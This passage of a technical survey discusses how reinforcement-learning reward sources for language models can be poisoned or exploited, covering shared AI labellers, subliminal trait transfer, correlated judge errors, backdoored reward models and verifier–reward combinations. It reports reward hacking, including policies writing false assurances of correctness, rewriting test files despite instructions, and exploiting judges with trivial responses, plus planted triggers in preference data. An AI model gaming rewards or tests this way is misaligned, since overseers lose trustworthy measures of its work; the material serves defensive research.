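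Training reward models on separate datasets has a drawback, because each dataset teaches some skills better than others. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets and found that UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on safety, regardless of the number of examples. If a developer trained one reward model on each dataset and took the median score, most of the models would be weaker than the best one on any given prompt. The median only works well if most of the models are both accurate and unpoisoned, so a developer needs at least three independent datasets for each important kind of prompt.

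Those datasets may not need to be large. HelpSteer2 contains only 10,681 pairs, but a reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on it from Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench. The same base model trained on HH-RLHF, which is more than ten times as large, scored 73.9%. The expense comes from labelling each pair carefully. At least three people rated every response in HelpSteer2, and two more joined when the first three disagreed strongly. The team kept only the three ratings that agreed best, which also makes it harder for one dishonest labeller to have any effect.

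### One AI labeller, many datasets

Two datasets can have different prompts, responses and publishers but the same AI labeller. GPT-4 labelled about 62% of the pairs in the RLHFlow mixture, across five of its ten datasets. GPT-3.5, also from OpenAI, labelled another 6%, and people labelled the remaining third.

Reward models that look diverse can also depend on the same labeller. Wang and colleagues list five public reward models that were trained on data generated by GPT-4, although their base checkpoints come from the Llama, Mistral and Yi families. An ensemble of three of these models with different bases would still depend on GPT-4.

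The most likely result is an unintentional error shared across datasets. If GPT-4 overrates a certain style of answer, every dataset it labels will contain that preference, and the reward models trained on those datasets will learn it. People also make many mistakes, and in studies that Shen and colleagues cite, human judgements agreed only 73% to 76% of the time. But different people tend to mislabel different pairs, and reward models tolerate scattered errors well. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of labels at random, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. An AI labeller can make the same mistake every time, and collecting more labels from it doesn't correct the error.

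Deliberate corruption could spread the same way. Someone who tampered with a labelling model, or discovered a phrase that reliably biased its labels, could influence every dataset it labelled afterwards. This could happen even if the datasets shared no prompts or responses, in which case an audit for duplicate records would not detect the problem.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A language model may also pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to the trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model that favored a certain animal generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest, and the student came to favor the same animal. Inspecting preference data might therefore not reveal a trait planted in the model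 that wrote or labeled it.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between models with different starting values, training data, sizes and architectures. Earlier work by Cloud and colleagues had suggested that the effect depended on a shared base, because transfer between unrelated models failed in their tests and their theoretical explanation was for students that start with the same parameters as their teacher. The table shows the 2026 results for students that learned from sampled numbers, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. The gain is the probability the student gave to the chosen animal minus the probability given by a matched student whose teacher had no such preference, in percentage points.

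| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control run | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting values and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting values and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

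The preference therefore did transfer between different models, but usually much more weakly. Transfer was stronger when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, not just from sampled text. Those experiments also included Qwen models and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on training adapters instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in instruction-tuned models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, the effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when training updated every parameter. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in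 only 13% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity, which the student learns from the teacher. It also found that the trait passed on only with adapters, and it argues that the trait can't pass between different models because each represents concepts differently.

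Tang and colleagues, however, saw transfer when they trained all 160 million parameters of a Pythia model. The results may be compatible, because Tang and colleagues worked mostly with much smaller models that had no instruction tuning and measured changes in probability that might never show up in a written answer. Many of their strongest results between different Pythia models also came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability. Even if the effect requires adapters, it could matter here, because developers often use adapters for reward-model ensembles.

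None of these three teams trained a reward model on preference pairs, where the effect may be weaker. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so a reward model can't learn to favor a hidden trait that is equally present in both. It could learn to favor the trait if the trait were more common among the preferred responses. That could happen if a model with the trait wrote a disproportionate share of them, or if the labeller had the trait and it influenced its choices.

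A reward model should not share its base with the model that generated its training data. Nvidia's most accurate HelpSteer2 reward model was built on Nemotron-4 340B, and tuned versions of that model wrote 17% of the responses in the dataset. Nvidia built both models and had people do the labelling, so this overlap is no sign of a problem. But if someone had planted a trait in Nemotron-4 340B, the reward model could have inherited it from its base and been exposed to it again through its training data.

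### Disagreement between honest labellers

Separately collected data usually comes from different groups of people, who may sincerely want different things. Labellers in two countries can disagree about how blunt an answer should be or how much to defer to authority. Critics could fairly object that treating such disagreement as a sign of poisoning will punish minorities for their values, and that taking the median imposes the middle view.

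HelpSteer2 shows how hard it is to separate careless labelling from sincere disagreement. Wang and colleagues removed labellers who consistently disagreed with others and dropped about 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings were too far apart. They acknowledge that some of those differences reflected personal preference rather than misunderstanding. All their labellers lived in the United States, which they list as a possible source of bias. Filtering by agreement may remove sincere dissenters as well as careless workers. Like learned trust weights, it would probably miss an attacker who lies only when a trigger is present.

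Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions, however. Early in the project, agreement on helpfulness was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.71 after the team clarified how its guidelines applied to difficult cases and tightened quality control. Removing unreliable labellers accounts for part of that increase, so the figures don't show how much the clearer guidelines contributed.

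Preference data can protect against poisoning even when the labellers have similar values. A developer can recruit two groups from the same population through different contractors, give them different prompts and responses, and have both follow the same instructions. Both datasets then depend on those instructions, but this is fairly safe because a few pages of guidelines are much easier to check for tampering than 100,000 labels. If the groups still disagree sharply, the developer has more reason to suspect an error or an attack.

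A developer that wants to represent several populations should decide openly how to weigh their views and protect each group's data separately. For example, it could train three reward models per population, each on independently collected data, and take the median within each group before combining the groups. One corrupt dataset could not then override the other two from the same population, and an unusual view could still count without majority support across all populations. This would require three datasets per population, which few developers are likely to collect.

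## Reward models and judges from different makers

A developer who wants separate reward sources can take them from different companies, which have their own staff, code and checkpoints. An attacker who tampers with one company's release then reaches only the models that depend on that release. Researchers have mostly studied whether models from different companies make different mistakes, which is a separate question. Much of their evidence concerns judges, which are general language models prompted to grade answers, without the special training on preference data that reward models need.

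### Nine judges from seven families

In the panel for which Kohli measured an average error correlation of 0.39, two judges came from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. Kohli also simulated a panel whose judges had the same individual error patterns but erred independently. The table compares the real and simulated panels on this task and three others.

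| Test | Effective number of judges | Majority vote, real panel | Majority vote, independent judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

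On the three reasoning tests, the real panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated one. On RewardBench, which is closer to a reward model's work, the shortfall was only about 7 points because the judges made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were even more alike. The best single judge clearly beat the vote on every test except MNLI, although a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know which judge that was. Giving accurate judges more weight hardly helped.

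All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of the wrong answers were defensible. On average, 35% of people had chosen the same wrong answer as the panel, and 36 of the 51 items were among the third of items on which people disagreed most.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 for two judges from one company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. A shared company mattered more on RewardBench, where it raised the correlation by 0.11. The least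 similar pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of 0.16. A developer can therefore find judges that err differently, but only by measuring their errors.

### Accurate models make similar mistakes

Nine judges are a small sample, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM, where 33% would be expected from random choices. On the Hugging Face leaderboard they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

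Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often on HELM and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. A shared architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face. Agreement also rose with accuracy. According to the paper's regression, two HELM models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face the difference is 5 points.

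Taking the median of an ensemble works well only if most of its members are accurate, but the most accurate models also tend to share their remaining mistakes.

### When every model is wrong

Figures for pairs of models can understate how often every member of an ensemble is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this co-failure rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an ensemble always outputs one of its members' answers, its accuracy can't exceed one minus the co-failure rate, whatever rule picks the answer. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, a co-failure rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%, depending on the method of calculation.

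No calculation from pairs could have guaranteed the right answer here. This example, adapted from Chen's proof, has three models (A, B and C) and four questions. The table lists which models get each question wrong.

| Question | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and any two models are wrong together on one. This is the rate expected if their errors were independent (½ × ½ = ¼), so every pairwise correlation is zero and the effective number of members is three. But the co-failure rate, the share of questions that all three models get wrong, is zero in case 1 and 25% in case 2.

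The co-failure rate also doesn't measure how often a majority of members are wrong. A majority vote would be wrong on three of the four questions in case 1 but on only one in case 2, even though case 2 has the higher co-failure rate. A developer who rewards a policy with the median score should therefore count how often most members are wrong, because the median can be wrong even when some members are right.

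Chen uses a simple model to explain why the problem grows with the number of members. Suppose that a share π of questions defeats every model, and that on the others each model errs independently with probability α. The co-failure rate of m models is then

π + (1 − π) · αᵐ

With π = 0.05 and α = 0.3, the rate is about 14% for two models and 5.2% for five. Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the rate never falls below 5%. In the MATH-500 data, the simpler of the two predictions was accurate for pairs, but the true rate for all 67 models was 2.5 times the predicted rate.

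Seventeen problems are too few to estimate that ratio precisely. Errors in the answer key could also explain some of them, since a wrong key would mark every correct answer as wrong. In a separate programming test, Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models still failed on 5 of the 63 problems.

The format of a test strongly affects how often all models fail the same question. In a comparison of 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA set, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the answer options and put the questions to 18 models, all 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, they would all miss a given question about three times in ten million, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model really understands.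 Preference tests have only two options and probably hide even more. A low co-failure rate on such a test is weak evidence about a policy that is free to write anything.

### The choice of baseline

Models can be wrong together more often than chance simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and each model errs on 10% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, with errors that are independent within each half. Each model is then wrong 40% of the time overall. Two models are wrong together (0.1² + 0.7²)/2, or 25%, of the time, compared with 16% if their errors were independent across the whole test. This gives an error correlation of 0.375. Nine such models would count as about 2.25 independent ones, almost the same as Kohli's nine judges on MNLI.

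Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that researchers can't say models agree too much without first choosing a baseline for how much independent models should agree. They reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, with whom they share an author. Their baseline came from psychological testing and gives the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

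Φ(aᵢ · θⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones. Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. They estimated all three quantities from the models' answers. On HELM, this baseline explained most of the apparent excess agreement, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

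A baseline of this kind can also hide real similarity, because if every model in the data has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues fitted the baseline to OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer seemed correlated. A correlation among them appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They could not determine whether the HELM models were unusually alike. On Hugging Face they did find clusters, which corresponded more to model families and contributors than to subjects the models were good at.

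This dispute leaves the raw counts unchanged. All 67 models still failed on 17 problems, and nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 still count as about two. The dispute does affect the claims that models are more alike than expected, including the shortfall of 8 to 22 points and the ratio of 2.5. Kohli's simulation allowed for difficulty by sorting items into three groups based on how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only about 7% of the 22-point shortfall. Some items that people find easy may be hard for language models, so a measure of difficulty based on the models' answers might explain more.

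The right baseline depends on the developer's purpose. To predict how accurate an average score will be, the developer needs the total correlation, because an overrated response does the same damage whatever caused the error. When looking for a shared source of corruption, it makes sense to remove the effect of difficulty first, as long as the comparison includes enough unrelated models to show what the suspected ones have in common.

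### Training against four model families

Tests with fixed questions can't show what happens when a policy is trained for thousands of steps against an evaluator whose weaknesses it can exploit. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve school mathematics problems. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct, so training didn't require the correct answers. The policy first served as its own evaluator, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, because the policy had learned to write assurances of correctness that the evaluator accepted.

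The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had learned to produce kinds of wrong answers that most of the evaluators rewarded.

This failure occurred even though averaging logarithms lets a single low score reduce the reward considerably. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the combined reward is the same as if all four had given 31%. To earn close to the maximum reward, the policy needed high scores from all four evaluators, though one of them was the policy itself. The experiment did not test a median. The result shows that models from four families can share an exploitable flaw even when no attacker has planted it. In another run, with the policy again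 as its own evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse by including the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts.

### Whether attacks transfer

Experiments on deliberate attacks are more favorable to diversity. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find poor responses that a chosen reward model scored highly. They attacked one reward model from Skywork and two from Nvidia, and human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks worked. Each reward model had a different weakness. Responses that fooled one Nvidia model did not fool the other, and attacks involving the Skywork model transferred only weakly. Since the two Nvidia models share a maker but have different base checkpoints, this result supports varying the base more than varying the maker.

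The search method accounts for part of the result. It favored responses that a second reward model scored low, so it tended to miss weaknesses the two models shared. In the attack on Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model, the second model was Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter one, so the attack was very unlikely to transfer to it. The attack on the 70-billion-parameter model used a different second model, so its failure to transfer to the larger one is better evidence. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss responses that every reward model scores too highly.

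*HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models from five families on a fixed set of response pairs. Each pair contained a good response and one that exploited a possible flaw in reward models. The models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but each did poorly in at least one category, and their weaknesses varied. In pairs where the exploiting response left out expressions of uncertainty, one model preferred the good response only 21% of the time and another only 40%. These two models belong to different families, but both are built on Llama 3 models. An ensemble could correct many of these weaknesses if only a minority of its members shared each one.

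Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, found much stronger transfer between judges. They tuned a system to raise the scores that a Cohere judge gave to a small model's answers, and the average score rose by 0.64 points on a ten-point scale. Scores also rose with three judges not used in the tuning, by 0.49 points for GPT-3.5, 0.31 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku. Human ratings barely changed, from 6.22 to 6.24. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the judges were responding to a clearer layout, at least on mathematics and reasoning questions, where accuracy had not improved.

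These results may differ because the searches had different objectives. Bukharin and colleagues searched for responses on which two reward models disagreed, and found peculiarities of single models. The Cohere experiment maximized a score, as ordinary policy training does, and found something that several judges rated highly. When the score comes from an ensemble with a median or a strict average, a policy gains little from exploiting one member's weakness and much more from exploiting a weakness that most members share.

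### Shared mistakes and shared corruption

A defender against poisoning needs to know whether one attacker could corrupt several reward sources. The defender can't determine this from correlated mistakes, because models can make the same mistakes without sharing any source.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. But unexpected events would produce a high correlation even among models with no data, checkpoint or labeller in common. If all three models give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three make the same large error, even if 20% was the best possible estimate. Two perfect forecasters, who gave every event its true probability, would have identical errors and a correlation of one.

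The three models did share one real bias, which was to overestimate how often the answer would be yes. Spiro suggests that overlapping training text, similar feedback training and similar architecture may explain the correlation. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters had a similar pattern of errors across five topics, so the models may have picked up human habits from their training text, though five topics are very few for such a comparison. In any case, models from three companies can acquire the same human bias without an attacker.

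The opposite case, in which reward models share a backdoor but have uncorrelated errors, is more dangerous because a rare backdoor hardly affects error correlations. Suppose that three companies build reward models from their own base checkpoints but train them on copies of the same poisoned preference dataset. On a benchmark of 1,000 clean pairs, each model is wrong on 100, and any two are both wrong on 10, as expected by chance, so their error correlation is zero. A developer selecting for low error correlation would choose these three over three clean models with a correlation of 0.4, although all three poisoned models prefer the bad response when the trigger is present.

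In Chen's formula, such a backdoor counts toward π, the share of cases on which every model fails. The mathematics problems in that share were common enough to show up in a test of 330 questions, but an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never appears in a test.

Real judges have a flaw of this kind, though nobody is known to have planted it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges from several makers, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, on trivial responses that contained no answer. Some judges accepted them as correct up to 80% of the time. A benchmark of genuine attempts would contain few such responses, so the flaw would hardly affect the correlations measured on it.

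Correlations can still help a defender estimate roughly how much averaging will reduce ordinary errors, and an extreme value can point to an undisclosed connection. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in HELM, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement of a direct relationship between the two models. Difficult questions could explain why both were wrong, but hardly why they chose the same wrong option almost every time. A developer who saw such a figure for two reward models would have good reason to ask both companies what the models had in common, and to count them as one source in the meantime.

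## Combining verifiable and learned rewards

Reward models from different companies can still depend on the same preference data or base checkpoint. A program that checks answers contains no language model and isn't trained on preferences, so an attacker who corrupts HH-RLHF or a Llama 3 checkpoint can't change its verdicts. Developers can use such a checker as a reward source in mathematics and programming. However, it could be corrupted through its own sources, and it examines only one property of a response.

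### How checkers and reward models fail

Checkers for mathematics and code usually return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A mathematics checker first extracts the final answer from the response and converts it to a standard form, then compares it with the reference answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends pass/fail rewards wherever a task allows them. They take almost no compute, they always give the same response the same score, and the developer knows exactly what they encourage.

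Reward models are more vulnerable to reward hacking than verifiable rewards are. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), Tao, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta trained a policy with only a reward model on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check. The average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero by step 150.

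Rule-based checkers more often reject correct answers than accept wrong ones. Tao and colleagues compared several scorers on 750 responses to 250 problems that earlier researchers had selected for their hard-to-verify answers.

| Scorer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify, a rule-based library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
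| Math-Verify as adapted in the training framework verl | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model with a low passing score | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model with a high passing score | 62.4% | 18.1% |

A checker that rejects correct answers can prevent training from improving a policy. When Tao and colleagues trained a policy on 2,000 problems of this kind with a checker alone, its average score on four ordinary benchmarks fell slightly, from 48.2% to 47.4%.

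### What a checker depends on

The three rule-based checkers in the table compared responses with the same reference answers, so the large differences between them came from their code. Developers often take this code from public libraries. Tao and colleagues used the Math-Verify library, as did *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026). A malicious change to Math-Verify could have affected both projects, even though they used different reward models.

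A checker also depends on its reference answers. If an attacker changes one, the checker rewards a wrong answer and rejects the right one every time the problem comes up. In programming, test cases play the same role, but they cover only some inputs, so a program can pass them all and still misbehave on an untested input.

Whoever supplies the prompts can also influence training without changing the answers or the code, because the prompts determine the situations in which the policy earns a reward.

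These parts are still easier to audit than preference data. A developer can read the code, recompute a sample of the answers, and run the checker on responses that are known to be right or wrong. Developers can't check in the same way whether a judge really preferred one response to another.

### Verifiers that are themselves models

Some of what developers call "verifiers" are language models that compare a response with a reference answer or decide whether it meets a list of requirements. They handle unusual wording better than rigid rules do, but they start from a base checkpoint and are usually fine-tuned on more data, so an attacker can corrupt them in the same ways as a reward model.

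*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, 2026) turned each instruction into a checklist and had a language model judge each item. The reward was the share of items the response met. This improved performance on IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can grade exactly, by up to 11.1 percentage points. As in an ensemble, averaging reduces independent errors (with K items, the variance is at most 1/(4K)). But one model judges every item, so a bias planted in that model can affect the whole checklist.

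When the policy served as its own verifier, training collapsed, as it had for Rentschler and Roberts. The policy learned to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Preventing this required labelled examples for the verifier and a penalty for approving too much.

A reward described as verifiable may contain a learned model that is easy to miss. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, check answers to multiple-choice medical questions and subtract two penalties. One penalty uses a pretrained text-embedding model to detect responses that state the answer without reasoning, so a developer counting the origins of this reward has to include that model.

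### Four ways to combine the scores

Let c be the checker's result, 1 or 0, and let s be the learned score. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

reward = w · c + (1 − w) · s

A gate multiplies the two, after a function g has converted the learned score to a number between 0 and 1:

reward = c · g(s)

A wrong answer then earns nothing, whatever its learned score.

HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, confines learned scores to ranges set by the checker. It separates the responses to a prompt into those that passed and those that failed, and rescales the learned scores within each group to a number t from 0 to 1:

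reward = −a + 2at for a failed response

reward = 1 − a + 2at for a passed response

With a = 0.05, wrong answers get between −0.05 and 0.05, and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks responses by correctness first and uses the learned score only to order responses with the same result. For training, it then replaces the rewards with evenly spaced values from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst.

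Suppose a policy writes three responses to a mathematics problem. Response A is correct, B is correct but advertises a product, and C is wrong. An unpoisoned reward model would give them 1, 0 and 0. A poisoned one adds 3 points to C because a trigger is present. The table uses w = 0.5 for the weighted sum, the logistic function for the gate and a = 0.05 for the ranges.

| Response | Checker | Learned score | Weighted sum | Gate | Ranges | Ranking |
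|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.05 | +2 |
| B: correct, with advertisement | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C: wrong, with planted bonus | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.05 | −2 |

The wrong answer wins under the weighted sum and comes last under the other three methods. Pronesti and colleagues point out that a weighted sum guarantees that correct answers rank above wrong ones only if w is greater than (1 − w) times the range of the learned score. If the score has no upper limit, a high enough score can outweigh correctness at any w below 1. Limiting the score to between 0 and 1 and setting w above 0.5 prevents this.

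*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) requires the gate g(s) to be positive, because a negative value would give a correct answer less than the zero that a wrong one gets. A poisoned learned score can then push a correct answer's reward almost to zero, but never below a wrong answer's.

### When the checker is wrong

Ranges and ranking place every response the checker accepts above every response it rejects, so a wrong answer that the checker accepts beats all the rejected responses, however low its learned score. Under a gate, a low learned score can still take away most of that answer's reward.

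Damani and colleagues tested this with an arithmetic task in which the policy had to return both a program and its test file. The policy was instructed not to change the tests, but the checker ran whatever tests the policy returned. Policies trained on the checker's reward alone learned to rewrite the tests, and did so more than 96% of the time even with a penalty for diverging from the initial policy.

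The researchers then multiplied the checker's result by a learned score, the estimated probability that a response came from a set of demonstrations rather than from the policy. Cheating fell to 1%, and accuracy on the original tests rose from 20% to 60%. The learned score worked even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. Adding the two rewards was less effective, because a response that cheated still earned the checker's point.

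The flaw in this checker was easy for a learned model to recognize, and the learned model kept training alongside the policy. The learned model and the policy started as copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if that model contained a backdoor. The experiment still gives a reason to prefer a gate to a strict ranking when the checker might be corrupt, because an attacker must get a bad response past both reward sources to promote it through a gate.

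### When the checker can't distinguish the responses

A checker cannot rank the responses to a prompt when they all pass or all fail, and the methods differ in how they handle these cases. VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues' method in the last row, uses a learned score only when all the responses fail.

| Method | All responses pass | Some pass and some fail | All responses fail |
|---|---|---|---|
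| Weighted sum | Learned score decides | Either source can decide | Learned score decides |
| Gate | Learned score decides | Checker first, then learned score among correct answers | No reward |
| Ranges or ranking | Learned score decides | Checker first, then learned score | Learned score decides |
| VeriGate | No preference | Checker decides | Learned score decides |

If a policy solves a problem with probability p, G independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail about 66% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues measured how often this happened with two models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Every attempt failed for 39% to 46% of the prompts in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and for 78% to 83% of those in a harder collection.

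A poisoned reward model would therefore control much of the training on hard problems under ranges, ranking or VeriGate. HERO's narrow ranges would not prevent this, because GRPO, the training algorithm HERO uses, normally divides differences in reward by their standard deviation within the group. A difference of 0.1 between two failed responses can then have as much effect as a difference of 1. A simple gate avoids the problem, but the policy then learns nothing from prompts on which every attempt fails.

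### What HERO and G3PO measured

In October 2025, Tao and colleagues reported experiments with HERO on two base models. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The middle column gives average accuracy on four benchmarks that also have easily checked answers, and the last gives accuracy on the 250 hard-to-verify problems, as judged by GPT-4o.

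| Reward | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Checker alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Weighted sum, 10% checker | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Weighted sum, 50% checker | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Weighted sum, 90% checker | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The best weighted sum was only 0.4 points better than the checker alone on either test. HERO did much better, but part of its advantage came from a separate feature that gives more weight to prompts whose learned scores vary widely. Without that feature, it scored 60.8% and 69.4%. The feature could also help an attacker, because a large planted bonus would increase the variation and draw more training to the triggered prompt.

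Pronesti and colleagues reported similar results for G3PO in November 2026. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy on the MATH dataset, with a learned model that scores each reasoning step. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 42.1% with G3PO and 37.4% with the checker alone. Three weighted sums gave between 36.0% and 39.5%. G3PO also scored higher than the checker alone on medical questions (65.2% vs. 62.7%) and on assessing the risk of bias in clinical trials (59.5% vs. 57.7%).

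The researchers credit the strict priority of the checker, but that can't be the whole explanation if the learned scores lie between 0 and 1, as their averages suggest. The best weighted sum gave the checker a weight of 0.8, which would also keep every correct answer above every wrong one, yet it scored 2.6 points lower. The even spacing of the ranks may have helped. Some of the difference could also be chance, because the mathematics results come from a single training run per method.

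Both papers measured performance on tasks, and neither tested resistance to poisoning. The most relevant result comes from Pronesti and colleagues training three times as long as usual. With a plain sum of the two rewards, the average learned score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. With G3PO, the learned score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. The policy trained with G3PO still exploited the learned score, but lost less accuracy by doing so. The flaws in the scorer were accidental, and a planted flaw could be much larger.

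The G3PO mathematics experiment would also be a poor template for a defense, because the policy and the learned scorer both came from the Qwen2.5 family. Agrawal and colleagues used the same scorer with other Qwen2.5 policies, and they too trained on MATH.

### Different rewards for different tasks

Developers of general-purpose models often use a different reward for each kind of task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the AI company StepFun, describes such a system.

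| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Logic, instruction following and code | Rule-based checkers |
| Science and mathematics | Learned verifiers |
| Tasks without a checkable answer | Reward model fine-tuned from StepFun's own language model |
| Web search | Language model that compares the answer with the expected names or items |
| Research reports | Language model that applies a scoring guide |

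StepFun classes science and mathematics as verifiable but uses learned verifiers for both, because these verifiers improved results by an average of 2.0% over Math-Verify. This choice makes its rewards more dependent on trained models.

The system has many reward sources, but a given response usually gets its main score from only one. If a user asks how to break bad news to a relative, there is no reference answer to compare with and no test to run, so the score comes from the reward model alone. The programs that check the policy's code would not counteract a backdoor in that reward model. This affects a large part of training, since in each round StepFun's policy writes 4,096 responses to reasoning prompts and the same number to prompts about human preferences.

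*OMNI-THINKER* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides tasks in a similar way. It uses exact checks for mathematics and code. For factual questions, the policy answers from a list of candidates so that a program can match the text. For creative writing, only a language-model judge supplies the reward.

Programs can still check some features of open-ended responses, such as their length or language. StepFun gives no reward to responses that mix languages inappropriately, invent citations or make overconfident claims. A program can detect a change of language fairly easily, but recognizing overconfidence takes judgement. To diversify the reward for advice or conversation, a developer needs several learned rewards with separate origins.

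### What a correct answer leaves unchecked

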